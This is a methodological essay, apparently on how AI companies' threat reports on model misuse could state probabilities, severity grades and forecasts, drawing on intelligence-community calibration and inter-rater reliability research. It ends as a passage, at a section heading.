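Giving a range addresses most of this objection, because it shows how imprecise the estimate is. The word "likely" on its own is at least as imprecise, but readers have to guess by how much. Budescu also suggests letting writers narrow the standard range when they have good evidence, for example by writing "likely (65%–75%)".

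Analysts may find numbers unnatural at first. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that added scores out of ten to its probability words between 2004 and 2011. Its members initially resisted numbers, especially percentages, because readers might think they had been scientifically calculated. They got used to them, and the head of the trial reported that analysts paid more attention to their judgements as a result. This is one manager's account of one unit, so it shows that the practice is workable but not how much it helps.

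Some readers are also bad with numbers. In experiments by Wintle and colleagues and by Mandel and Irwin, people who were better with numbers understood the official ranges better, though the correlations were modest. Dhami and Mandel accept that numbers are harder to get from analysts and easier for some readers to misunderstand. They argue that training and practice can reduce these problems but that words are inherently vague, and they conclude that agencies should reconsider relying on them.

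In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former American analyst makes a different complaint. Of the thousands of assessments the analyst wrote and edited, only a tiny percentage used the Directive 203 framework. The analyst proposes four levels instead of seven, arguing that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. The directive does not ask for that much precision, since its "likely" covers 25 points, but the account of how rarely analysts use the scale should be taken seriously. Fewer levels would be easier to remember but would hide differences that matter to a defender.

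Writers may also avoid numbers because they want to persuade. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, ran one experiment with members of the public and another in which academic researchers described findings to policymakers. When senders had an incentive to persuade, they became 25 to 29 percentage points more likely to choose words over numbers. They also slanted words more than numbers, and recipients were persuaded. AI companies have an interest in how readers react to their reports, so the finding is a reason to ask them for numerical ranges, though it does not show that any company chose its words to mislead.

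Numbers do not reliably protect a writer's reputation. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that for low-probability forecasts, numbers helped forecasters' credibility if the event happened, but words helped more if it did not. For high-probability forecasts, the format made no difference. The main reasons to use numbers are therefore that they are clear and allow the forecasts to be checked later.

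### The companies' own phrases

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all qualify their claims, and some of their phrases resemble official ones. None of the claims in this table came with a percentage range.

| Phrase | Claim | Nearest official meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "highly likely" (OpenAI) | A scam centre is in Myanmar | 80–90% in Britain, above 90% in NATO |
| "very likely" (OpenAI) | A scam comes from Nigeria | 80–95% in the US, above 90% at the IPCC |
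| "high confidence" (Google) | Criminals used AI to help find and exploit an unknown flaw | A rating of the evidence, with no probability |
| "consistent with" (Anthropic) | Public reporting links the hotel hackers to Midnight Blizzard | None |
| "suspected" (Anthropic) | GTG-1002 was state-sponsored | None |

Even the official scales don't settle which of OpenAI's two claims is stronger, and the company may simply have varied its wording.

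Google's "high confidence" could mean that the claim is almost certainly true or that the evidence is sound, which is the ambiguity ODNI's rule tries to prevent. The claim also has two parts that may deserve different probabilities. Google inferred the use of AI from the style of the attack code, which is good evidence that a model helped write the code but weaker evidence that a model helped find the flaw.

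"Consistent with" is weaker than it sounds, because the same evidence can be consistent with several culprits. Anthropic may have meant only that it found nothing to contradict Microsoft's attribution, or it may have meant that the attribution was probably correct.

Threat reports also introduce claims with phrases such as "we assess" or "we believe". Kent pointed out that a literal reader could count the uncertainty twice. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75 percent, then "we believe it likely" would mean 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56 percent, which writers almost never intend. Kent thought that only "likely" should express the odds. A company could prevent the confusion by stating that "we assess" marks a judgement and does not affect its probability.

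### Probability words cannot define severity

If Anthropic had followed the American rules exactly, it might have written, "It is very likely (80–95%) that this campaign was a significant escalation." The sentence would have a proper term and range, but OpenAI could still have disagreed with it while accepting every fact about the campaign.

Kent's board needed only to agree on the probability of an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951, because the attack would either happen or not. Before analysts can do the same for "escalation", someone has to say what has increased and compared with what. Neither Directive 203 nor the British Yardstick defines "escalation" or "incremental", because both cover how analysts express their certainty about a claim, whatever the claim is.

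Another reason to keep severity out of the probability sentence is that people interpret vague probability words partly by how severe the consequences would be, as Wintle and colleagues note from earlier research. A reader may therefore take "likely" to mean a different probability in a report about espionage than in one about spam, even if both writers mean 70 percent.

Anthropic's main claim about GTG-1002 is that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to attack roughly 30 organisations, in a "significant escalation". Here is one way to separate the parts of that claim. The probability, the confidence rating and the reason for that rating are invented, because Anthropic did not publish its grounds for the attribution.

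| Part | Rewritten text |
|---|---|
| Severity | Claude worked with less human direction than in the extortion case we reported in August 2025, although people approved the main steps. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and we confirmed a handful of break-ins. It relied mostly on common open-source tools. |
| Likelihood | It is very likely (80–95%) that the group worked for the Chinese state. |
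| Confidence | We have moderate confidence in this attribution. The choice of targets and the operators' working habits support it, but we have no direct evidence of who employed them. Payment records could change our estimate. |

The severity row gives the earlier case as its baseline and reports autonomy, harm and novelty separately, so readers can see that the campaign escalated in autonomy but not necessarily in harm or novelty. It omits the estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, which would need its own unit and confidence statement.

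The rewritten version would also make it easier to follow later changes, such as Anthropic's softer wording about state sponsorship in September 2026. ODNI requires American analysts to explain how a major judgement differs from what they published before. If both reports had given a probability range, a reader could have seen at once whether the judgement had changed.

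## How well calibrated intelligence judgements are

With a fixed probability range, readers know what an analyst means by "likely", but the analyst may still be wrong. Researchers can check how often by comparing many forecasts with what happened. Several teams have done this with intelligence analysts, and their results conflict.

### How to score a forecast

To measure calibration, a researcher groups forecasts by their stated probability and counts how many in each group came true. If an analyst made 50 forecasts at 80 percent, 40 should have come true. The analyst was overconfident if only 30 did and underconfident if 48 did.

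The Brier score measures accuracy as a single number. It counts an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

Suppose an analyst gives three events probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and only the first happens. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, which average 0.18. A perfect score is 0, and somebody who answered 50 percent every time would get 0.25. The 0.7 forecast accounts for about nine-tenths of the total error, because squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

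A good Brier score requires discrimination as well as calibration. Discrimination is the ability to tell events that will happen from events that won't. The score splits into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

Uncertainty depends only on how common the events are. If 30 of 100 possible attacks happen, the uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. Two hypothetical analysts forecast those 100 possible attacks.

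| Analyst's forecasts | Discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for every attack | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 60% for the 30 that happen, 40% for the rest | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The analyst who always said 30 percent was perfectly calibrated but did not help defenders decide which attacks to prepare for. The other analyst was badly calibrated but separated the real attacks from the rest without a mistake, so defenders who knew this analyst's habits could treat 60 percent as a yes.

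### The Canadian forecasts

The most encouraging results come from a Canadian government unit covering the Middle East and Africa, apparently the one mentioned earlier that added scores out of ten to its probability words. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examines 1,514 forecasts that the unit's 15 analysts made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts wrote the numbers in internal versions of their reports, and two experts from outside the unit judged what had happened.

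In 94 percent of cases, the forecast was on the right side of 50 percent, and the mean Brier score was 0.074. Most of the calibration error was underconfidence, especially on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes showed that making the forecasts more extreme, for example by changing 75 percent to 90, would have cut the typical gap between forecast and reality from 12.7 points to 4.6. But they derived and tested this correction on the same forecasts, so it might help less with new ones. They advise other agencies not to use it without first studying those agencies' own forecasting records.

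The main result also excludes about a fifth of the forecasts with numbers, because the events were too loosely defined for a clear yes or no. When Mandel and Barnes included these forecasts and gave them partial outcomes, the Brier score rose only to 0.090, so the exclusions do not explain the good result.

Their later study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), covers 3,622 forecasts expressed in words. Mandel and Barnes could translate only 2,013 of them into numbers, because the wording of the other 1,609, or 44 percent, was too imprecise. They again found very good calibration and discrimination, with some underconfidence.

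*Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reviewed about a decade of this Canadian research. The forecasts were accurate whether or not the analysts had assigned numbers, but they became substantially less accurate if readers applied their own meanings to the probability words.

### Scoring forecasts that have no numbers

Most published forecasts, like those in threat reports, describe events vaguely and give no percentages. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, found a way to score them. They took 237 forecasts from 14 documents, mostly by the private intelligence firm Stratfor but including two American intelligence estimates. Several readers wrote down the probability that the document implied for each forecast event. Other people, who had not seen the documents,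 then judged whether the event had occurred.

This gave clear outcomes for 187 forecasts. On average, the probabilities differed from how often the events happened by about 11 percentage points, which is good calibration. Discrimination looked poor, because even events that did not happen had received an average probability of 52 percent. Lehner and colleagues attribute this partly to authors leaving out obvious forecasts and preferring to write about things they expect to happen, which puts most of the probabilities in a narrow band.

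Vague wording made it harder both to assign probabilities to the forecasts and to judge whether the forecasts came true. One American estimate described Turkey as determined to eliminate a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq. Three readers put the implied probability that Turkey would do so at 30, 50 and 70 percent. The two people judging the outcome then disagreed about whether it had. Across all the forecasts, when both judges gave a definite answer, they agreed 79 percent of the time.

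Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, used a similar method on 41 reports from American intelligence agencies and got much worse results. They turned passages from the reports into 99 questions and asked experienced analysts what probability each report implied. They also put the questions to a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies. Participants traded shares in each outcome with points instead of money, and the market price served as the forecast.

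The probabilities implied by the reports differed from the outcomes by an average of 42 percentage points, compared with 30 for the market's. Of 24 events that the reports seemed to give about a 70 percent chance, only eight happened. The market's probabilities were better calibrated but were also too high overall.

In *Too soon to tell* (2019), Mandel disputed the comparison. The readers had made their own forecasts before reading each report, and these were about as accurate as the market's, with a Brier score of 0.194 against 0.188. The probabilities they attributed to the reports were less accurate, scoring 0.252, and correlated at 0.52 with their own forecasts. The study may therefore have measured the readers' opinions and their difficulty interpreting the reports, as well as the reports' accuracy.

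Mandel's criticism weakens the case for the market, but the reports were still hard to interpret. On 83 questions, at least two readers estimated what the report implied, and on 22 of these their estimates differed by 50 points or more. A policymaker reading these reports would have had the same difficulty.

The questions were also narrower than the reports. To illustrate their method, Stastny and Lehner invent a warning that a country will be "more at risk of widespread internal violence" and turn it into a question about whether two groups will clash before a set date, with at least 100 deaths in a week. The warning could be sound even if that clash never happened.

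### Why the studies disagree

The largest recent study found severe overconfidence. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. They estimated the chances that statements about world affairs were true, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than all other countries combined. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance were true only 57 percent of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50 percent to everything.

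The table compares the studies. Except in the last row, the typical gap is the square root of the calibration error, in percentage points.

| Source of the probabilities | Judgements | Typical gap | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian analysts' own numbers (Mandel and Barnes) | 1,514 | 13 | Underconfident |
| Readers of published forecasts (Lehner and colleagues) | 187 | 13 | Mixed |
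| Readers of American reports (Stastny and Lehner) | 99 | 31 | Events happened less often than implied |
| American prediction market (Stastny and Lehner) | 99 | 22 | Events happened less often than forecast |
| Officials answering a survey (Friedman) | 50,408 | 33 at "90 percent" | Overconfident |

Friedman's officials answered quickly and alone. The Canadian analysts wrote about regions they knew, and managers and often colleagues reviewed their forecasts. The analysts also had to defend their judgements to policymakers, which may have made them cautious. These differences could explain much of the conflict, although nobody has asked both kinds of group the same questions under both conditions.

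Calibration also depends on the type of question. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian analysts on the populations of cities. The analysts were underconfident when judging whether one city was larger than another, but overconfident when asked for a range that they were 90 percent sure contained a city's population. After a training course they became less confident on both tasks, which improved their ranges but made them more underconfident when comparing cities.

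An AI company therefore can't assume that its investigators are overconfident just because Friedman's officials were, and it can't use the Canadian formula to correct their forecasts. It would need to keep its own record of their forecasts and the outcomes.

### What vague categories lose

Companies might object that their forecasts are too rough for numbers to add anything. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested this objection with 888,328 percentage forecasts, which 1,832 participants made on 380 questions about world events in a tournament from 2011 to 2015. The researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of the category it would fall into under a vaguer vocabulary, then measured how much worse the Brier scores became.

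| Vocabulary | Categories | Average loss, all forecasters | Average loss, best 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability terms in Directive 203 | 7 | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Low, moderate or high confidence | 3 | 11.8% | 236% |
| Verbs such as "we assess" | 2 | 31.4% | 562% |

The figures in the last column look dramatic partly because the best forecasters' scores were already close to zero. A 98 percent forecast for an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 75 percent raises the score to 0.0625, which is more than 150 times as high but still good.

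Ordinary forecasters lose almost no information when they use the seven official terms instead of exact percentages, so a company could use the standard ranges with little loss. Writing "we assess" loses far more, because readers learn only that the writer thinks a claim is more likely true than false. Writers also lose a lot of information if they give a confidence level in place of a probability.

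The researchers rounded the numbers afterwards, so the experiment does not show how the participants would have forecast in words. Participants made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the questions closed, and forecasts about events several years away may not support as much precision.

### Could companies meet the same conditions?

Explicit numbers, clear outcomes and feedback make it easier to be well calibrated and to prove it. Numbers are the easiest of these for companies to supply. The Canadian analysts were well calibrated without them, but readers needed their words translated into numbers, and nearly half the forecasts in the later study were too vague to translate. The company claims examined in the previous section also lacked probability ranges, which could be added without new evidence.

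Clear outcomes are harder to get. Severity grades have none, and a court case or a defector may settle an attribution only years later, if at all. A company can check a forecast on a fixed date if it defines the event beforehand. Calling a case an "escalation" often implies a forecast that others will copy the method, and a company could state and score that forecast separately.

Weather forecasters and experienced bridge players are so well calibrated partly because they get quick feedback on whether they were right. Feedback may not be essential, since the Canadian analysts apparently did well without systematic scores. But *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010) warns that experts who rely only on critical reviews of their own work often learn the wrong lessons. The paper also reports that many people in the intelligence agencies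 resisted scoring forecasts.

Threat reports contain too few forecasts to give analysts much feedback on their calibration. If a perfectly calibrated analyst makes five independent forecasts at 80 percent confidence, there is a 26 percent chance that three or fewer will come true, so such a result would be weak evidence of poor calibration. With 20 such forecasts, the chance that 12 or fewer come true is only about 3 percent.

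A company could build a larger record from forecasts that it doesn't publish. Investigators could estimate the chance that a banned group will return within 30 days, or that a suspected victim will confirm a break-in. The company could check many of these forecasts within weeks. It would learn whether events its investigators call 80 percent likely happen about 80 percent of the time, though good calibration on these questions would not guarantee good calibration on forecasts about the whole threat.

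### Turning a prediction into a forecast

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic assessed that more individuals and organised groups would "continue to adopt AI frameworks", meaning software that lets AI agents work through the steps of an attack. This prediction is almost bound to come true, because it has no deadline and one more group would be enough to fulfil it. The version below could turn out to be false. Its probability and threshold are invented, since Anthropic gave neither.

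| Part | Anthropic's wording | Rewritten forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | "we assess" | 70 percent |
| Event | "adopt AI frameworks" | A group uses software in which AI agents carry out at least two steps of an attack on a real target without a person directing each step |
| Threshold | "more actors" | At least ten groups, each with its own GTG number |
| Date | None | Anthropic stops the activity between December 2026 and August 2027 and reports it by 31 December 2027 |
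| Source of resolution | None | Anthropic's public threat reports, read by two outsiders who do not know the stated probability; a third settles disagreements |

The dates cover the same nine months of the year as the September 2026 report. At least five groups in that report appear to fit the definition, including the Russian hotel hackers and a group of Chinese-speaking operators whose lead agent handed out work to many others. The two outsiders should first count the groups in that report that fit, to test the definition and to check that ten would be a real increase.

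The forecast's Brier score will be 0.09 if ten or more groups appear and 0.49 if fewer do. If Anthropic publishes no threat report for the period, the forecast should be void, because the lack of a report would not mean that attackers had stopped using frameworks.

Anthropic's choice of cases and any improvement in its detection could still affect the count. Outsiders could reduce both problems by counting frameworks in a random sample of the same number of banned accounts each year, but Anthropic would have to give them access.

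A question's wording can also affect the answer. Friedman asked some officials a question and others its opposite, and the two average probabilities added up to 110 percent instead of 100. Anthropic could ask half its analysts for the chance of ten or more groups and the other half for the chance of nine or fewer. If the averages added up to well over 100 percent, the wording would probably be pushing the estimates up.

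The rewritten forecast covers only adoption. Anthropic also predicted that attacks would become more sophisticated, faster and larger in scale, and each of those claims needs its own forecast. Speed could be measured as the median time from first access to data theft. The September report mentions one breach that took only hours and another in which an attacker went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic would need to record such times in every case before it could forecast the median. The claim about sophistication can't be scored until Anthropic says how it would measure sophistication.

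## How far analysts agree with one another

A company has to have several people grade the same case to find out whether its severity grades are reliable. Guru and colleagues report no such test for ARiES. OpenAI publishes only the Breakout Scale category it settled on, so readers cannot see whether its investigators disagreed. The closest evidence comes from intelligence and computer security, where researchers have asked many people to rate the same reports, sources and software flaws.

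### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two analysts sort the same 100 cases of misuse into "incremental" and "escalation". Each calls 80 cases incremental, and their labels match on 80 of the 100.

| | Analyst B: incremental | Analyst B: escalation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A: incremental | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Analyst A: escalation | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Agreement on 80 percent of cases sounds good, but two people who usually say "incremental" will often agree by luck. If they had handed out their labels at random in the same proportions, both would have said "incremental" in 64 percent of cases (0.8 × 0.8) and "escalation" in 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2). Chance alone would therefore produce 68 percent agreement. Cohen's kappa, a measure from 1960, shows how much of the remaining 32 points the analysts achieved:

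kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These analysts score so low because they agreed on only 10 of the 30 cases in the table where at least one of them saw an escalation. Escalations are the cases readers most need to know about.

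Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If each analyst had called 50 of the 100 cases incremental and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would be 50 percent and kappa would be 0.60. But if two analysts each call 95 cases incremental, they can agree on 90 without ever escalating the same case, and their kappa is then slightly below zero. A company that reports a kappa should therefore publish the table used to calculate it.

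For numerical scores, researchers use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the cases rather than between the analysts. One version measures absolute agreement, which matters for comparing companies. If one analyst scores three cases 40, 60 and 80 and another gives them 50, 70 and 90, the ordinary correlation is 1, but the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.89 because the second analyst always scores ten points higher.

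### Rating intelligence reports

ODNI applies the standards in Directive 203 to both finished reports and the analysts who write them. Its assessors use a detailed rating scale with criteria such as how well a report describes its sources, explains uncertainty and considers alternatives. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman point out in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* that the directive assumes people can apply these standards consistently. In *The ODNI rating scale issues abound*, van Gelder (2019) wrote that little research had apparently been done on whether they can.

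In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues tested the assumption with 15 raters and 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. The raters had all begun or completed a research degree in the humanities and had marked essays before. In a two-hour training session, they marked sample reports in groups of three and discussed their differences until they agreed on how to read the criteria. They then spent four days rating the reports alone, using eight of the scale's nine criteria.

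| Number of raters averaged | ICC | Benchmark used in the study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | Poor |
| 2 | 0.50 | Fair |
| 3 | 0.61 | Good |
| 15 | 0.90 | Excellent |

Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three raters. But the reliability of 0.61 is an average over every possible group of three, with a 95 percent interval from 0.42 to 0.80. A company that picked three analysts could end up with a group whose ratings are much less reliable than average.

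Removing one criterion improved reliability almost as much as doubling the number of raters. The raters agreed very little on whether a report used "effective visual information where appropriate". Without that criterion, three raters reached an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.76, while six raters using all eight criteria reached 0.77. A company with an unreliable severity scale should therefore look for the questions its analysts disagree on before it pays for more analysts.

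These raters had never used the scale, and experienced assessors might be more consistent. But real intelligence reports are harder to judge than self-contained exercises. The study tested the scale's reliability, not its validity. *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) describes three tests that agencies have used: whether analysis met the standards, was accurate and made a difference to a decision maker. It finds none of them perfect.

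### Grading sources with the Admiralty Code

Military intelligence has a much older rating system, the Admiralty Code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War and NATO later adopted. An officer gives the source a letter, from A ("completely reliable") to E ("unreliable"), and the information a number, from 1 ("confirmed by other sources") to 5 ("improbable"). F and 6 mean the officer cannot judge. The officer is supposed to choose the letter and the number independently, so a doubtful report from a completely reliable source might get A4.

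In practice, the two grades tend to match. Baker, McKendry and Mace studied an American army field exercise in 1968 and found that 87 percent of the ratings were matching pairs such as A1 or C3. B2 alone made up 74 percent of all ratings. Some matching is reasonable, because reliable sources tend to supply true information. If two officers each gave B2 to 74 percent of reports at random, they would agree on B2 for 55 percent of the reports, which would make the code look more reliable than it is.

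Baker and Mace then compared the ratings of officers on an intelligence course with the school's own answers. The officers differed from the school about 15 percent of the time when rating the source and 49 percent of the time when rating the information. A flow diagram that led them through the decision in simple steps did not improve their ratings.

*Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes both studies and adds an experiment with 37 army captains. The captains imagined a report that their camp would be attacked the next day, and estimated the probability of the attack for each rating the report might carry. They repeated the tasks two weeks later.

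The captains largely agreed on the order of the ratings. When Samet compared the rankings of every pair of captains, the average correlation was 0.89. But they disagreed widely on the probabilities they assigned to the ratings. Estimates ran from 40 to 80 percent both for a report from a "fairly reliable" source and for "possibly true" information. The average for "improbable" information was about 21 percent, but at least one captain's estimate was above 50 percent.

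AI companies could have the same problem. Their analysts might all agree that GTG-1002 was worse than the phishing group that used ChatGPT, yet disagree about whether to score it 60 or 90. A ranking is enough for a manager deciding which case to investigate first, but a regulator comparing two companies' cases needs a given score to represent the same severity at both.

The captains also found it hard to keep the two parts of the code separate. Only ten treated the letter and the number as independent, and 24 said they could not truly judge them independently. Analysts who score autonomy and uplift separately may have the same difficulty, because a model that works alone for hours seems likely to have helped a great deal.

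More recently, *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) found that the weight readers give each half of the code depends on what they are asked. The study tested 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts. When asked how trustworthy a piece of information was, they gave more weight to the source. When asked how accurate it was, they gave the source no extra weight, and in one of three comparisons they gave more weight to the information's own rating.

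Kelly and colleagues also asked the analysts some questions twice to see how consistent each person was. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had found that people were less consistent when the letter and the number conflicted, as in A5. The new study measured inconsistency with a different formula and found instead that analysts were least consistent when the letter and number matched. The earlier result may have come from the formula used, so companies should choose their measure of agreement before they see the ratings.

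People can evidently use a scale for decades and still disagree on what its grades mean. The Admiralty Code has been in use for about 80 years, and Irwin and Mandel were still reviewing ways to improve it in 2019.

### Scoring software flaws

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is closer to a severity scale for misuse. Security teams use it to score software flaws from 0 to 10 and decide which to fix first. An evaluator answers eight questions about a flaw, such as whether the attacker needs a victim to do something, and a formula turns the answers into a score. The score falls into one of five bands: none, low, medium, high or critical.

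Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who used CVSS at work to each score four flaws from a set of eight. They concentrated on three questions that experienced users had called troublesome. They measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, on which 0 means no agreement and 1 means complete agreement.

| Question | Flaw | How raters split | Finn's coefficient |
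|---|---|---|---|
| Does the victim have to do something? | Harmful code runs when anyone opens the page | 58% yes | 0.02 |
| Does the victim have to do something? | The victim must click a malicious link | 76% yes | 0.25 |
| Does the damage reach beyond the flawed component? | Five different flaws | About 60% no | 0.04–0.08 |
| Does the attack come over the network or locally? | A malicious file opened in Google Chrome | About 70% network | 0.33 |
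| Does the attack come over the network or locally? | A malicious file opened in Adobe Acrobat | About 60% local | 0.21 |

All of these coefficients count as poor or very poor. For another flaw, about 60 percent of raters said the attacker could work across any network, and nearly 30 percent said the attacker had to be on a neighbouring one. That split looks similar to the others, but the coefficient was 0.75 because the formula treats "network" and "neighbouring network" as adjacent answers, so the disagreement counts as minor. A severity scale with ordered grades requires a similar choice about how much weight to give disagreements between adjacent grades.

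The official guidance answers some of these questions. For example, it counts opening a page as an action by the victim. But the guidance is spread over three documents, and about 30 percent of participants had never read them. People who used the documents while scoring gave more correct answers, but people with more years of CVSS experience did not. An earlier study by Allodi and colleagues found that experience improved accuracy, so the effect of experience remains uncertain. Wunder and colleagues conclude that the disagreement has more to do with the scale than with the people using it.

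Some people also work backwards from the score they want. One participant admitted choosing an answer arbitrarily because it brought the total down to "low". A formula can't prevent this if the analyst sees the score while filling in the answers. An AI company could reduce the temptation by having its analysts commit to their answers on autonomy, uplift and harm before anyone calculates a grade.

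### When people disagree with themselves

Nine months after the main survey, Wunder and colleagues asked 59 of the participants to score two of the same flaws again. The descriptions had not changed, but 68 percent of them put at least one flaw in a different severity band. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43 percent) changed.

Of the ratings that changed, 27 went up and 24 went down. This near balance suggests that much of the change was random rather than the result of participants all becoming stricter, although some may have learned more about CVSS in the meantime.

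Analysts at an AI company might be more consistent, because they know far more about their cases than a survey can provide. But if they also changed their own grades 43 percent of the time, a reader could learn little from one case graded "high" in March and a similar one graded "medium" in December. The average across hundreds of cases would be much steadier, because upward and downward changes would mostly cancel out.

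### What raters disagree about

Raters in the studies disagreed on several kinds of question. The last column lists where similar disagreements could arise in judging AI misuse.

| Problem | Example from the studies | Possible equivalent in AI misuse |
|---|---|---|
| A boundary with no clear rule | "Fair" or "good" reasoning in an intelligence report | Whether someone who only sets up a system counts as its operator |
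| Several things under one heading | A criterion covering the quality of sources, data and methods | "Depth", meaning both an attacker's reach and the knowledge AI supplied |
| Missing context | How much damage a flaw could do in an unfamiliar system | Harm outside the company's own services |
| A case the scale was not made for | A missing safeguard that does no damage by itself | Malware that nobody has used yet |
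| Unknown weights | Criteria that raters privately considered more important | An overall grade that combines harm and autonomy |

Missing context may be the most serious of these for AI companies, since they seldom have evidence from victims. Participants in the CVSS survey commented 67 times that they lacked the context to judge a flaw's impact, but only three times that they lacked the context to judge whether a victim had to act. Wunder and colleagues left the impact questions out of their main analysis for this reason, so their figures do not measure disagreement about harm.

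Clearer definitions can resolve disagreements about where a category begins and ends, but not disagreements caused by missing evidence. If analysts can't answer "unknown", one will assume the worst and another will assume that nothing happened, so their scores will differ even though they know the same facts.

High agreement is possible on narrower questions. Wunder and colleagues also sorted 311 written comments from participants into categories. Two researchers wrote definitions, tried them on 40 comments, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions before sorting all the comments. Their kappa was above 0.75 on 11 of the 21 categories and above 0.4 on another seven. Practice and revised definitions probably helped, but the study gives no kappa from before the revision. The raters in the Directive 203 study also trained together, but one rater's scores were still unreliable,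 so training may not be enough when the questions are broad.

### How many raters are enough

Averaging several people's scores makes them more reliable because individual errors partly cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much. If *r* is the reliability of one rater and *k* is the number of raters, the reliability of their average is:

reliability of the average = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

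If a single rater's scores have a reliability of 0.4, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of four raters' scores a reliability of 1.6 ÷ 2.2, or about 0.73. Each extra rater raises reliability by less than the one before.

| Raters | Predicted reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.80 |
| 14 | 0.90 |

For Directive 203, the formula predicts 0.63 for three raters based on the single-rater figure of 0.366, close to the 0.61 found in the study. The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent, so one analyst rating a case too high doesn't make a colleague more likely to do the same. The study suited this assumption well because the raters worked under supervision and were not allowed to discuss the reports.

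Analysts at the same company may well make similar errors, because they learn the job from the same people, read the same logs and know how the company described its last big case. They may also have heard what a senior colleague thinks of a new case before they score it. If they all overrate attacks that use unfamiliar tools, averaging their scores will not remove the error.

Suppose 40 percent of the variation in one analyst's scores reflects real differences between cases, 30 percent comes from misjudgements that everyone at the company shares, and 30 percent comes from the analyst's own errors. Averaging four colleagues' scores cuts the part from individual errors from 30 to 7.5 but leaves the shared part at 30.

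If a company tests its own analysts against one another, it will mistake their shared errors for agreement about the cases. For example, if real differences between cases contribute 40 units of variation to the average of four analysts' ratings, shared errors contribute 30, and individual errors contribute 7.5, the company will calculate a reliability of (40 + 30) ÷ 77.5, or 0.90. But real differences account for only 40 ÷ 77.5 of the variation, or 52 percent. Averaging ratings from a hundred of its analysts could not raise that above 57 percent, because the shared errors would remain. With four analysts from different companies, each as error-prone as these but with no errors in common, the figure would be 73 percent.

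Discussion among analysts can bring out a fact that one of them missed, but it can also spread one analyst's mistake to the others. Marcoci and colleagues leave open whether talking through disagreements before averaging would have made their raters more reliable. A company can record each analyst's grade both before and after the discussion.

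## Whether structured analytic techniques help

Intelligence agencies have also tried to reduce error and disagreement by giving analysts written procedures to follow. These structured analytic techniques divide a judgement into steps, so colleagues can see how an analyst reached it and check each part. An AI company's investigators could use one, but the best-known technique has done poorly in experiments.

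### Where the techniques came from

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, devised the technique called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). His interest in such methods grew out of the case of Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet intelligence officer who defected to the United States. Some in American intelligence thought Nosenko was a plant, and Heuer concluded that they had not looked hard enough for other explanations of the suspicious events in the case.

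For years analysts could choose whether to use such methods. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the false intelligence about Iraq's weapons, Congress in 2004 required the agencies to use what the law called "alternative analysis", and Britain made similar reforms.

Artner, Girven and Bruce, in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a review for the research organisation RAND, follow a government guide that divides the techniques into three families:

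- diagnostic techniques, which bring assumptions and arguments into the open (ACH, or a check of key assumptions)
- contrarian techniques, which challenge the current view (a devil's advocate)
- imaginative techniques, which look for new perspectives and scenarios (structured brainstorming)

In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer called his method "a surprisingly effective, proven process", but few people had tested it. When colleagues suggested experiments in 2010, he replied that common sense was enough to show its value, and that he would be inclined to ignore any test that did not exactly replicate how agencies used it.

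### Applying the method to GTG-1002

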